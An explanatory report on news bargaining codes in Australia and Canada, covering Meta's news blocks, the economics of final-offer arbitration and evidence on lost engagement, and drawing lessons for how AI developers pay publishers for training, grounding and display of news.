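# Lessons from news bargaining codes for relations between AI developers and publishers

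## What a news bargaining code is, and how AI products use news

A news bargaining code is a law that pushes large online platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers, with a penalty or an arbitrator if the talks fail. Australia passed the first in 2021, aimed at Google and Facebook. Canada modelled its Online News Act of 2023 on the Australian law, and Indonesia issued a presidential decree on the subject in 2024. Legislators in the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Brazil have debated similar measures.

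AI developers now use these publishers' articles too, and the dispute over payment has started again with them. Some publishers have signed licensing deals, which let a developer use their content, usually for money, and others have sued. Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of both groups, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, for the trade magazine Press Gazette. Some publishers belong to both. In June 2026, for example, the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, by signing a commercial deal.

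### Where the advertising went

Newspapers long paid for reporting by selling advertisements. As readers moved online, advertisers followed them to search engines and social media, which can target ads at individuals far better than news sites can. Publishers also came to rely on these services for readers, many of whom reach articles through links on Google or Facebook. The industry calls these visits referral traffic. *News media bargaining codes* (Sandrini and Somogyi, 2026), which presents an economic model of these codes, cites a Pew Research Center count in which American newspapers lost 57% of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020.

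People disagree about how much of the loss the platforms caused. After a Senate hearing on the Australian bill in early 2021, Google published an analysis it had commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta. According to that analysis, Australian newspaper revenue fell from A$4.4 billion to A$3 billion between 2002 and 2018, and classified advertising accounted for 92% of the fall. Most of the classifieds went to specialist websites for jobs, cars and houses, and almost none to Google. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, opposed a similar UK law in *Breaking the news* (2023), arguing that those who lose out to competition have no inherent claim to compensation.

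Officially, the codes rest on bargaining power rather than compensation for lost advertising. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, announced in *Holistic, dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms* that news businesses relied on the dominant platforms but struggled to earn money from their content there. The government repeated the finding in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), calling the major platforms "unavoidable trading partners" for news businesses. It also gave a second reason to intervene, which was that the public benefits from journalism whether or not people pay for it.

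### What a link is worth

Publishers argue that platforms earn money from news even when nobody clicks. In 2023, a Google search for "Ukraine" put headlines and previews at the top of the page, where a reader could learn enough and leave. In *Paying for News*, which the Omidyar Network partly funded, Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate what platforms owe publishers for this. They counted impressions (each time a user sees a page that carries advertising) instead of clicks, estimated how much of the platforms' advertising revenue comes from news, and assigned half of it to publishers. By their estimate, Google owed American publishers US$10–12 billion a year, or 17.5% of its search advertising revenue, and Facebook owed them US$1.9 billion, or 6.6% of its advertising revenue. Because publishers get only half, the estimate implies that news accounts for about 35% of Google's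 search advertising revenue.

The platforms reply that they already send publishers valuable traffic for free. Google said it sent Australian publishers more than 3 billion visits in 2018, worth A$218 million. In *The Real Story of What Happened With News on Facebook in Australia*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, estimated that Facebook had sent them 5.1 billion visits worth A$407 million in the previous year. By the companies' own estimates, then, a visit is worth seven or eight Australian cents. Clegg also pointed out that publishers choose to post their stories, and that fewer than one post in 25 in a user's feed links to news. Google compared the proposed payments to charging a telephone directory for listing businesses. Berners-Lee (2021), the inventor of the web, raised a broader worry in *Submission 46*. He knew of no law anywhere that required payment for a link,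 and he thought free linking was fundamental to how the web works.

Some evidence weighs against these claims. Holder and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would be a randomised experiment, with news removed for some users and kept for others, but judged it impractical. Google later ran a similar experiment, described in Liu (2025), *Our experiment on the value of European news content*, in which it removed European news for 1% of its users in eight EU countries. According to Google's fuller account, the *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), daily users fell by 0.8%, search advertising revenue did not change, and the effect on revenue across all of Google's services was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Coalfire, an outside assessor, confirmed that Google had carried out the test and the calculations accurately.

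The result is hard to reconcile with a 35% share. Holder and colleagues had relied on a Swiss study in which people engaged far less with a version of Google that lacked news, but a live test with real advertisers is better evidence about revenue. However, the test removed news only temporarily and only for its participants, so it cannot show what would happen to Google's standing if news disappeared from search for good. Part of the gap also comes from how news searches are defined. Google's *Our response to the Provisional Report on the MDPM Inquiry*, written for a South African competition inquiry, put news-seeking queries at 0.91% of the total in 2024, counting only searches that bring up its "Top Stories" box in first position. A looser definition might include searches for a politician or a football club.

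Google closed its Spanish news service in 2014 rather than pay a compulsory fee. Sandrini and Somogyi cite two studies of the closure, one finding that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8–14% and the other that they fell by 10%. When Facebook blocked news links in Australia in February 2021, traffic to Australian news sites from within the country fell by about 13%, according to Axios' *News traffic in Australia drops after Facebook link-sharing ban* (2021), which used Chartbeat data. Publishers thus lost roughly a tenth of their visits when a large platform dropped them, while Google could detect no loss of revenue. Links seem to matter more to publishers than news does to platforms, at least in the short run.

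### Training, grounding and display

Everything above concerns links. AI products use news in three ways, and none of them works quite like a link.

Training uses text to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers gather the text by crawling, the automated copying of web pages, often months before anyone puts a question to the model. Search engines also crawl, but they do so to direct readers to the pages, whereas training sends publishers no visits. Some developers offer an opt-out, which lets a publisher refuse a specific use of its content. An opt-out can keep future articles out of future models, but it does not reverse past training.

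Grounding happens when a user asks a question. The system searches for current pages, fetches their text and gives it to the model, which uses it to write the reply. A chatbot needs grounding to report last night's election result, because its training ended earlier. If a publisher refuses access, the effect on grounding is immediate, because the system has to fetch each day's news.

Display is what the reader sees, an AI answer that the system writes from sources, as in Google's AI Overviews. The answer may cite and link to its sources, but it may also run to several paragraphs and leave the reader with little reason to follow the links. Snippets raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Rules about the length of an extract fit AI answers poorly, because an AI answer can convey the whole substance of an article without copying a sentence.

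In Sandrini and Somogyi's model, this can affect readers as well as publishers' income. Readers benefit at first when they can get a larger share of a story's value without leaving the platform. But the news site then loses business and spends less on reporting, and in some unregulated markets readers end up worse off than before. This result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions. Sandrini and Somogyi expect generative AI to raise the share considerably.

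Contracts tend to bundle different uses of news. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026), Google asked publishers who joined a pilot of AI-written article overviews in Google News and its Gemini chatbot to also grant broad rights over their content, including for training. Elsewhere, buyers are moving towards payment by use. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, observes that the large agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon seem to be slowing, while buyers have begun to pay when an article appears in an answer. He thinks publishers should also be paid for the archive behind the answers. The network company Cloudflare introduced a charge per crawl in July 2025, and *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) outlines a marketplace that would price blocks of text used in AI answers. The choice matters to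 publishers because a publisher paid per answer receives nothing for training, while one paid per crawl receives the same amount whether one person reads the answer or a million do.

### A bargain with nothing to fall back on

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform gains 10 from carrying one publisher's stories and the publisher gains 30 from the traffic. Economists call what each side gets without a deal its outside option. Here both outside options are zero, because the platform would show no stories and the publisher would get no visits. The standard solution, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, gives each side its outside option plus half of what the deal adds. The deal adds 40, so each should end up with 20. Before any payment, the platform gains 10 and the publisher gains 30, so the publisher would pay the platform 10.

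In practice neither side pays for ordinary links. The platform keeps its 10 and the publisher its 30, which is more than the publisher would get from an equal split. This is roughly what Google and Facebook mean when they say that publishers already do well. Holder and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they split only the revenue that the platform earns from news and leave out the publisher's gain from traffic. In this invented example, the platform would pay the publisher 5. Much of the argument over "fair payment" is about whether to count the publisher's 30.

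The 10 may overstate the publisher's bargaining power. If one newspaper leaves, the platform can show a rival's account of the same event, and Facebook told the ACCC in 2020 that its users readily substitute other content for news. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) argues that the same applies to AI search, because one publisher adds so little to the whole body of text that its threat to opt out is weak. If publishers refused together, the answers would get worse, so the paper favours collective bargaining. The numbers are different again for an AI developer that sends publishers few visits.

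Legislators designed bargaining codes to change this result. A code changes what happens when talks fail, but not the two gains. Suppose an arbitrator would order the platform to pay 6 if talks failed, with the stories staying up. The publisher's outside option rises from 0 to 36 and the platform's becomes 4. These already add up to 40, so there is nothing left to bargain over, and the two sides settle at 6 without going to arbitration.

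This works only up to a point. If the arbitrator would award 12, the platform does better to drop the publisher and take zero, a step known as news withdrawal. Sandrini and Somogyi find the same ceiling in their model. A platform will voluntarily pay something for news if its users absorb enough of it without leaving the platform, because better journalism draws people in. In the simplest version of the model, the highest rate a law can impose before the platform prefers withdrawal is exactly twice the rate the platform would have chosen for itself. The best rate for society is higher than that, so a payment large enough to fund the journalism legislators want may also drive news off the platform.

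### The instruments

Governments and companies have tried several ways around the problem, and bargaining codes are only one of them.

A voluntary deal does not change the law. Google promised US$1 billion over three years for its licensing programme, Google News Showcase, and had signed nearly 450 publications by early 2021. It wanted Australia to accept payments through Showcase instead of payments for links. Most licensing deals between publishers and AI developers are also voluntary, though some follow a lawsuit.

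Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers the right to authorise or refuse online reuse of their articles by digital services, except for links and very short extracts. The right is less useful to publishers that depend heavily on traffic from those services.

Competition authorities can also set rules for how a dominant firm deals with publishers, or use an inquiry to get the firm to pay them. Google agreed to pay South African media houses 688 million rand at the end of a 24-month inquiry by the country's Competition Commission, according to The Citizen's *Google to pay R688 million to SA's media houses*.

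A levy with offsets taxes a platform but reduces or cancels the tax if the platform pays publishers. Australia's parliament passed one in August 2026. According to the law firm JWS in *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), the charge is 2.75% of a large platform's Australian digital advertising revenue, and each dollar paid to a news business reduces it by A$1.50 or A$2, depending on the publisher's size. Liability depends on users and revenue, so a platform can't avoid the charge by removing news.

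Under a bargaining code of the original Australian type, a platform's binding duties begin with designation, the official act that makes it subject to them. The platform must then negotiate in good faith with registered publishers, who may bargain as a group. If three months pass without agreement, a publisher can call for final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose between the two. VoxEU's *The ACCC's bargaining code* praised the design, calling it "decentralised regulation" because the regulator never has to work out the price of news itself. Some codes also exempt a platform from these duties once it has made acceptable payments or deals.

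## Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021

### From inquiry to bill

In December 2017 the Australian government directed the ACCC to examine how search engines, social media and news aggregators affected competition in media and advertising. *Is Australia's News Media Bargaining Code a Model for Saving Journalism?* (Molitorisz and Attard) traces the inquiry to pressure from senators who feared for the future of public interest journalism. The ACCC's final report, published in July 2019, recommended that the platforms write codes of conduct for their dealings with publishers, including a commitment to negotiate fairly over revenue. It did not recommend compulsory arbitration at that stage.

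In December 2019 the government told the ACCC to help platforms and publishers agree on voluntary codes by November 2020. According to the explanatory memorandum from the Parliament of Australia, the ACCC soon reported limited progress and thought agreement on payment unlikely. The pandemic was also cutting publishers' advertising revenue. On 20 April 2020 the government told the ACCC to develop a mandatory code instead. The ACCC released a draft in July, and the bill reached Parliament on 9 December.

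Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC during these years and became the code's best-known defender, explains in *Making tech giants pay for news was a success the first time* that the design came from the rules for ports and similar bottlenecks. Exporters with only one port to ship from would otherwise have to accept its owner's terms, so the regulator makes the two sides negotiate, and an arbitrator sets the fee if they fail. Sims compares the platforms to the port owner. The comparison is imperfect because a port that turned away all its cargo would have no business left, while news was only a small part of Facebook's feed.

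### The steps of the code

Under the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), the Treasurer decides whether to designate a platform. The Treasurer must first consider whether there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the company and Australian news businesses, and whether the company has already made a significant contribution to the news industry through agreements, including agreements to pay for news. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant". The Treasurer must also give the company 30 days' notice.

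Publishers must register with the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, which checks that they mainly produce news for Australians, follow professional standards and earn more than A$150,000 a year. They can then open bargaining by notifying a designated platform. Refusing to talk or making a clearly unreasonable offer would probably breach the duty of good faith. The maximum penalty is the greatest of A$10 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if a court cannot work out the benefit, 10% of its annual Australian turnover.

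If three months pass without a deal, the parties go to mediation, which lasts two months unless both agree to extend it to four. After that, only the publisher can call for arbitration. The two sides choose a panel of three, and ACMA fills any seats they can't agree on. Each side may request information from the other once, though neither has to reveal trade secrets. Each then proposes a lump-sum payment to cover two years, and the panel has 35 business days to choose between the two offers. Without extensions or disputes over information, the process takes a little over eight months.

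The panel must weigh what the publisher's news is worth to the platform, what the platform's traffic is worth to the publisher, and each side's costs. It must also consider the imbalance in bargaining power and whether the payment would place an undue burden on the platform. Google and Facebook, which said they were giving publishers traffic for free, had complained that the ACCC's first draft was one-sided. The government responded by pointing out that the panel would now count the value of that traffic. The Australian Treasury's review of the code's first year, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), noted that some publishers might receive little or nothing from arbitration, but that the law prevents a panel from ordering a publisher to pay the platform.

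### Why final offers pull the two sides together

Major League Baseball uses final-offer arbitration to settle players' salaries, and *Batter Up* (Luttrell and Poddar, 2020), an analysis of the ACCC's proposal, takes its title from the sport. An ordinary arbitrator, by contrast, may name any figure, and if arbitrators tend to split the difference, both sides gain by exaggerating. Suppose a platform offers A$8 million and a publisher asks for A$20 million. Splitting the difference gives A$14 million. If the publisher asks for A$30 million instead, it gets A$19 million.

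In final-offer arbitration, the panel must choose one side's figure without changing it. Suppose both sides expect the panel to consider some figure between A$8 million and A$12 million fair, with every figure in that range equally likely. If the platform offers A$8 million and the publisher demands A$20 million, the platform's offer is always closer to the panel's figure, so the publisher gets A$8 million. If the publisher demands A$12 million instead, it has an even chance of winning and gets A$10 million on average. The platform also has reason to moderate its offer, because an offer of nothing would always lose to a demand for A$12 million.

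The incentive to make moderate offers depends on how well the parties can predict the panel's view. If the fair figure might be anything from A$1 million to A$30 million, bold offers make sense. No panel had priced news in search results before, and the platforms held most of the data. The rule also has an exception that lets the panel adjust the more reasonable offer if both offers would seriously harm Australian consumers or the supply of news.

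### The ban on discriminating against news

The code forbids a designated platform from treating publishers differently in crawling, indexing, ranking or displaying news because they registered, gave notice to bargain or received payment. Without this rule, a platform that has to pay for news might stop showing the publishers that ask for money. The platform also may not favour unregistered publishers over registered ones. The ban covers all of the company's digital services, including those that the Treasurer has not designated.

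This stops a platform from dropping a single newspaper, which would be the least disruptive form of news withdrawal for it. The platform can still drop all news, since that singles nobody out. In the cost-benefit analysis attached to the bill, the government listed the restriction or withdrawal of digital services among the possible costs of a mandatory code. Both companies had already threatened something of the kind. Facebook went further than Google, which spent months campaigning against the bill and, in an "experiment", showed some Australians older and less relevant news.

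### The blackout

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 17 February 2021. The next day Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news, and users everywhere from seeing Australian news. It also blocked many pages unrelated to journalism. SBS News reported in *'Irresponsible'* that these included the pages of government health organisations, domestic violence services, unions and the Bureau of Meteorology. Bostock (2022), in *Facebook took down Australian government pages to gain leverage*, adds hospitals, emergency services and charities. The ban came during fire season, when Australia was about to start vaccinating against Covid-19.

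Facebook called the wider blocking a mistake. In 2022 former employees alleged that it was a negotiating tactic, and the BBC's *Facebook accused of deliberately disrupting Australia emergency services* summarises the documents they gave to the Wall Street Journal. Facebook had a long-standing database of news organisations but built a new tool that treated any page as a news publisher if 60% of what it shared was news. It planned to start removing pages before they had any way to appeal. When staff raised concerns, a product manager replied that the policy and legal teams wanted to be "over-inclusive and refine as we get more information". This is good evidence that Facebook knowingly made the block too broad, but weaker evidence that it meant to block fire services, because the documents also suggest it was trying to exempt government pages. Meta, as Facebook renamed itself later in 2021,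 blames a technical error for the failure to exempt them.

The blackout led the government to change the bill within a week. Ministers announced four changes on 23 February in the Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021). The Treasurer would have to consider existing deals before designating a platform, and give it a month's notice. Paying publishers different amounts in the ordinary course of business would not count as discrimination. Mediation would come before arbitration. The Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, told reporters in the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021) that Facebook had agreed in return to restore news and negotiate with publishers in good faith. Parliament passed the amended bill on 25 February, and it took effect on 3 March.

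The first of the four changes mattered most. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called the result "the best possible outcome in Australia", according to the documents. Sims now thinks the concession suited the publishers as well.

### Deals without designation

When the government estimated the cost of the code, it assumed that two platforms would come under its binding duties and that 75% of bargaining processes would end in arbitration. No Treasurer designated a platform, and no arbitration panel ever met, but publishers still reached deals. Google began signing them in mid-2020, while the law was still a draft, and most large publishers had contracts with both Google and Facebook within months of its passage.

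A threat can do this if carrying it out would be worse for the platform than making the deals. Designation would have exposed Google and Facebook to claims from every registered publisher, with a panel choosing the price. It would also have required them to give notice of algorithm changes and to share information about users' engagement with news. Perhaps worst, it would have set a public price for news that larger countries could copy. A publishers' negotiator told Molitorisz and Attard that Australia is "a little country" and that the companies' real worry was the European Union. After the February amendment, each contract also counted as a reason not to designate. The Australian Treasury thought that, because nobody knew how many would be enough, the companies may have signed more contracts than they believed the law required. Sims says they signed their deals within about six months,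 much faster than if the government had designated them.

The companies also chose what they paid for. The contracts cover Google News Showcase and a Facebook news tab, two little-used products that launched in Australia in 2021. Google had pressed for payment through Showcase, which one negotiator attributed to fear of setting a precedent of paying for links.

This arrangement left individual publishers with little recourse. The Treasurer had to consider a platform's contribution to the whole industry, so a publisher that got nothing could only complain to the government. SBS, the public multicultural broadcaster, started preliminary talks with Meta in February 2021. In July Meta told SBS, without explanation, that it would not negotiate. Meta later told the Australian Treasury that its budget was limited and that some publishers would inevitably miss out.

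### Who got deals, and for how much

The Australian Treasury counted 23 agreements with Google and 13 with Meta by late 2022, covering 24 publishers or groups of publishers. Twelve had deals with both companies, including News Corp, Nine Entertainment, Seven West Media, Guardian Australia and the national broadcaster, the ABC. Eleven had deals only with Google, including SBS and The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. Network Ten had a deal only with Meta. The number of newspapers and websites covered is much larger because some agreements were collective. Country Press Australia bargained on behalf of about 160 regional titles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, on behalf of 24 small publishers.

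Commercial radio's trade association said that 90% of networks had failed to reach a deal with Google and 95% with Meta. Several lifestyle magazines and city guides also missed out, and Google blamed their "commercially unreasonable expectations". The A$150,000 revenue threshold kept the smallest outlets from registering.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much Google and Meta paid. Sims put the total at about A$200 million a year in mid-2021 and later at about A$250 million. Molitorisz and Attard collect other estimates, which put Meta's share at A$70 million a year, consistent with Sims's statement that Google paid about 70% of the total. They also report estimates that Google paid A$70 million a year to News Corp, A$30 million each to Nine and Seven West, and A$12 million to the ABC. If these figures are right, about three-quarters of Google's money went to three companies.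 Sims points out that some small publishers received more per journalist than large ones.

The contracts contain strict confidentiality clauses. The Australian Treasury asked for details while reviewing the code, but neither side gave any. Publishers defended the secrecy too, and some of the negotiators thought it had got them better terms. The Treasury nevertheless judged the code a success, on the grounds that the deals were highly unlikely to have happened without it and that some publishers had hired journalists. The first claim is well supported, but the second relies on what publishers chose to report. The Treasury suggested that the government consider letting the ACCC obtain information about the contracts, but rejected requiring publishers to spend the money on journalism or to report how they spent it.

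### Meta stops paying

Meta's deals ran for three years. On 29 February 2024 it announced that it was winding down Facebook's news section in Australia and would sign no new deals there for traditional news. Publishers stood to lose about A$70 million a year as the contracts expired. In June, Nine, Seven West and News Corp announced a total of about 450 job cuts, and their executives put much of the blame on Meta. In August, Google was reportedly renewing some of its deals for a single year at 40% less, although its five-year contracts continued.

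The government called Meta's decision a "dereliction of its commitment to the sustainability of Australian news media", and publishers demanded designation. Sims had recommended designating Meta as early as May 2022, according to Mediaweek's *Rod Sims recommends Meta be designated under Media Code in new report* (2022). By 2024, the threat of designation was no longer effective. Canada's 2023 law had applied to Meta automatically, and Meta had removed news from its services there. The Australian code bound only platforms that carried news, so Meta could avoid it by doing the same in Australia. The Melbourne Institute's *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism*, also by Sims, notes that Meta had apparently said it would do so. Publishers would then have lost traffic from Facebook as well as Meta's payments.

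Designation carried a second risk, which the Australian Treasury had described in 2022. Several publishers believed that their contracts would end automatically if the government designated the platform that had signed them. Publishers with deals therefore had a reason not to want the law used on behalf of publishers without them. This reluctance no longer protected Meta once its contracts ran out, but it still protected Google, which was paying most of the money.

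In December 2024 the government announced the levy that Parliament passed in 2026. Sims asks why the government did not instead extend the original code to platforms that carry no news, a change that would have kept the arbitrator and the duty to bargain with every eligible publisher.

### Success or secret subsidy

In *Across the ditch, news bargaining code makes a difference*, Sims judges the code only by whether it corrected an imbalance of bargaining power. He cites the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that each policy instrument should serve a single aim. He told the Financial Times in 2021 that before the code, Google and Facebook dealt with publishers on a "take it or leave it basis". Afterwards they paid more than A$1 billion over five years. On this view, other policies should address whether the money was shared fairly and whether small publishers survived.

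His critics find this too narrow. The government said the code was meant to help sustain public interest journalism, but nobody can check whether the payments did so because the contracts are secret. American Affairs' *Australia's News Media Bargaining Code* quotes the journalist Bill Grueskin, who called the arrangement "a murky deal", and reports that scholars doubt it offers journalism a sustainable business model beyond continued payments from platforms. Molitorisz and Attard are more favourable. Their interviewees generally regarded the code as a success, but all of them had secured money from Google. Some still wanted publishers to report to the ACCC, in confidence if necessary, on what the money paid for.

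The timing supports Sims's view that the code caused the payments. Deals followed the threat of designation, and Meta stopped signing new ones in the second half of 2021, once designation looked unlikely. But if the code had corrected the imbalance in bargaining power, its effect should have outlasted the first round of contracts, and with Meta it did not. The code strengthened publishers' position with Meta only while Meta preferred paying for news to dropping it.

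The same interviewees, speaking in 2023, all thought the code should adapt to generative AI. The Act applies when a service makes news available, which includes reproducing it, linking to it or showing an extract. Parliament did not limit the term to those cases, so a Treasurer could argue that it covers an AI answer built on today's articles. Training would be much harder to bring under the Act, because a model can learn from an article without ever showing it.

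## Canada's Online News Act and Meta's withdrawal of news

Canada's Online News Act resembles the Australian code in most respects, but it has no designation step, so its duties apply to any platform that fits the Act's description. The Act became law on 22 June 2023, and within two months Meta had removed news from Facebook and Instagram throughout Canada. As of early December 2026, the block is still in place.

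### How the Act works

The Act covers "digital news intermediaries", online services such as search engines and social networks that make news available to people in Canada and have much more bargaining power than the outlets producing it. Such a company must notify the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the broadcasting regulator, and bargain with eligible outlets, which may act as a group. If they can't agree, they go to mediation and then to final-offer arbitration. The company can instead ask the CRTC for an exemption by showing that it already has agreements that pay outlets fairly and cover a wide range of them, including local ones. In August 2024 only Google and Meta came under the Act, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality*, a report by researchers at McGill University.

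Under the Act, a platform makes news available if it reproduces any part of the news or helps people reach it by any means, including an index or a ranking. A link alone is enough, and Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024) describes the Act simply as a requirement to pay publishers for linking to their content. The rule also covers links that a newspaper posts on its own Facebook page to attract readers. Meta objected that publishers post such links voluntarily and earn advertising and subscription revenue from the visits (Shankar, 2026, *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*).

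Like the Australian code, the Act does not require platforms to carry news, and a platform that stops doing so is free of all the Act's duties. Google also threatened to stop carrying news, before it accepted an exemption in return for paying Canadian outlets C$100 million a year.

Meta had less reason to settle. It had been reducing the prominence of news on Facebook since 10 February 2021, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). It also could not easily repeat the selective deals it had made in Australia, because a Canadian regulator would have had to approve the agreements. If the regulator refused, any eligible outlet left out of them could have demanded bargaining.

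### The block

Meta began blocking news on 1 August 2023 and finished by 9 August. Canadians who tried to post a link to an article saw a notice that read "In response to Canadian government legislation, news content can't be shared." People in Canada can't see posts from either Canadian or foreign news outlets, but readers abroad can still see Canadian outlets' posts.

Within weeks the public broadcaster CBC, the Canadian Association of Broadcasters and the publishers' group News Media Canada filed an antitrust complaint, accusing Meta of abusing a dominant position. Some critics blamed the government instead. The Week's *Meta's Canadian news blockade is about more than just money* reports that Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had warned that publishers could miss out on the payments they expected from the Act, lose their existing deals with the platforms, and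 lose referral traffic.

### What the outlets lost

Most of the measurements come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory. Canadian Heritage, the department behind the Act, partly funds its work.

Parker, Park and colleagues were already collecting Facebook data when Meta's block started. Their paper, *When journalism is turned off* (2024), compares averages from before and after the block, using posts from June to December 2023. It covers 987 pages of Canadian news outlets, 183 pages of politicians, commentators and advocacy groups, and 589 public groups about politics or local communities. Engagement, meaning reactions, comments and shares, fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook within four months. National outlets recovered a little in the autumn, partly because some of them post sport and entertainment that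 interests people abroad. The researchers also found that Meta had failed to block a few outlets.

*Old News, New Reality* followed in August 2024 and added four other platforms. The researchers compared 26 May to 19 June 2023 with the same weeks in 2024. Outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram combined, and 43% across all five platforms. Engagement grew by 24% on TikTok but fell by 22% on YouTube. Gains outside Meta's services totalled 600,000 a month, against a net loss of 8.2 million. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had become inactive on every platform.

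The same report estimates that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day. This estimate is much less certain than the other figures because Meta does not publish how often people in Canada see a post. The researchers instead multiplied lost engagement by ratios from American research (18 views per engagement on Facebook and 57 on Instagram). Nobody knows whether these ratios hold for news in Canada.

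Outlets outside large cities lost the largest share of their engagement when Meta blocked news. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) gathered almost nine million posts by 856 outlets on six platforms between January 2023 and December 2025. From the six months before the block to the six months after it, engagement fell by 89% for outlets in rural areas and mid-sized cities and by 48% for those in large cities. Rural outlets had few alternatives. By 2025, fewer than 5% of them were active on YouTube or TikTok, where video takes staff and money that a small newsroom may not have, and the share active on X had halved to 27%.

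These are all before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed over the same period. Facebook was cutting the visibility of news generally. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* finds that reactions to news posts were depressed from 26 June 2023, several weeks before the block, until December 2024. The editor of The Tyee, a Vancouver news site, told Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, that the site's Facebook engagement had been falling for a year before the block. Several owners of Canadian local papers were also in financial trouble. Postmedia restructured its debt, SaltWire sought protection from its creditors, and Black Press was sold.

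The block probably still accounts for most of the lost engagement on Facebook, because it stopped Canadians from seeing Canadian news there. The other causes matter more for the outlets that went silent, some of which might have done so without the block.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns visits and revenue, which engagement on Facebook does not measure. *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, a post by the technology writer Nick Heer on Pixel Envy, criticises the 2024 report for leaving out how news websites and apps had performed. Heer looked up traffic estimates from the analytics company Semrush and found mixed changes, most smaller than the fall in engagement. Publishers told Patterson (2024), reporting for Digital Content Next, that they had lost traffic and revenue, but they have an interest in the dispute. The Australian blackout of 2021 also cut visits to news sites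 by far less than 85%, though even that smaller loss would be serious for a local paper.

Peer-reviewed evidence on Meta's news block is sparse, and some of it concerns side effects. *Leveraging Canadian Health Care Worker Volunteers to Address COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* evaluates a project in which health workers corrected false claims about vaccines on Facebook. The organisers listed the block among the project's main limitations because it removed much of the content that volunteers would have answered.

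### How few people noticed

In July 2024 the Media Ecosystem Observatory surveyed 1,463 adults. Only 22% knew that news organisations could not reach Canadians on Facebook and Instagram, and even among users of the two services only 35% knew. Yet 70% of Facebook users said they read, watched, listened to or shared news there. For their 2026 report, Lavigne and colleagues asked about each platform separately and found that 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that Canadian outlets could not publish there. Because the questions differed, the figures don't show whether awareness grew, but most users still didn't know after nearly three years.

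Part of the explanation is that people use the word "news" loosely. When Lavigne and colleagues asked respondents to rate posts from 0 (definitely not news) to 10 (definitely news), a friend or relative's post about a major political event scored 5.4 on average. Someone who learns of a resignation from a cousin's post may well feel that they got the news from Facebook.

Among the users who knew about the block, 45% said they had started visiting news websites directly and 36% said they used a news app. This is the best evidence that publishers won back some of the readers they lost. But it comes from 605 people describing their own habits, and people who notice the absence of news are probably more interested in news than most. By contrast, the 2024 report found no sign in the posting data that Canadians had moved to outlets' accounts on other platforms.

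### The wildfires and the election

Wildfires spread through northern Canada soon after the block began. Local outlets had used Facebook in earlier fire seasons to publish safety orders and fire locations, but residents could no longer see their posts. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Meta of "putting corporate profits ahead of people's safety", according to The Hustle's *Meta vs. Canada is a long pattern of dismantling news*. Unlike in Australia in 2021, government accounts stayed visible. Parker and colleagues, relying on a Wired report, say those accounts did not do enough to counter confusion and false information or to reach small rural communities. No study has measured how much the block added to the danger, so the harm is plausible but supported only by individual accounts.

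Canada's federal election of April 2025 was the first held under Meta's news block. Voters could still find campaign news on Facebook and Instagram, but it reached them through influencers, screenshots, memes and videos, according to eNCA's *Meta news ban intensifying Canadians' legacy media break*. Angus Lockhart of the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, told the broadcaster that the news was "just not necessarily coming from those highest quality sources". Marketplace (2025), an American public radio programme, covered the same problem the day after the results came in. Neither report shows that the block changed anyone's vote or left people knowing less about the parties.

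### What filled the space

Parker and colleagues used software to sort about 45,000 images from a sample of 60 Facebook groups by content. Posts containing a screenshot of a Canadian news story rose from about 19 a week before Meta's block to about 68 a week after it. Posts linking to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week, so the groups shared far less news overall. In the political groups, though, the screenshots drew as many reactions as the links had before. Members still wanted to talk about the news, but publishers got no visits from the screenshots.

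The block's effect on false information is harder to assess because two measurements seem to conflict. Parker and colleagues matched the links shared in 244 political groups against a list of known misinformation sites. The share leading to such sites halved after the block, from 2.8% to 1.4%. The study covered about ten weeks before the block and twenty after it, so the number of these links fell from roughly 80 a day to fewer than 40. The researchers suggest that people who couldn't post links to ordinary news may have stopped posting links to anything resembling it.

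NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported an apparently opposite result. Engagement with sources it considers unreliable rose from 2.2% to 6.9% of the total after the block, according to The Star's *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024), a Reuters analysis. The two findings are compatible, because a share can rise without the amount rising. If engagement with unreliable sources had stayed the same, a 70% fall in engagement with all other sources would have produced these figures, and Parker and colleagues measured losses of about that size. Facebook users may have seen no more bad information than before, but much less good reporting.

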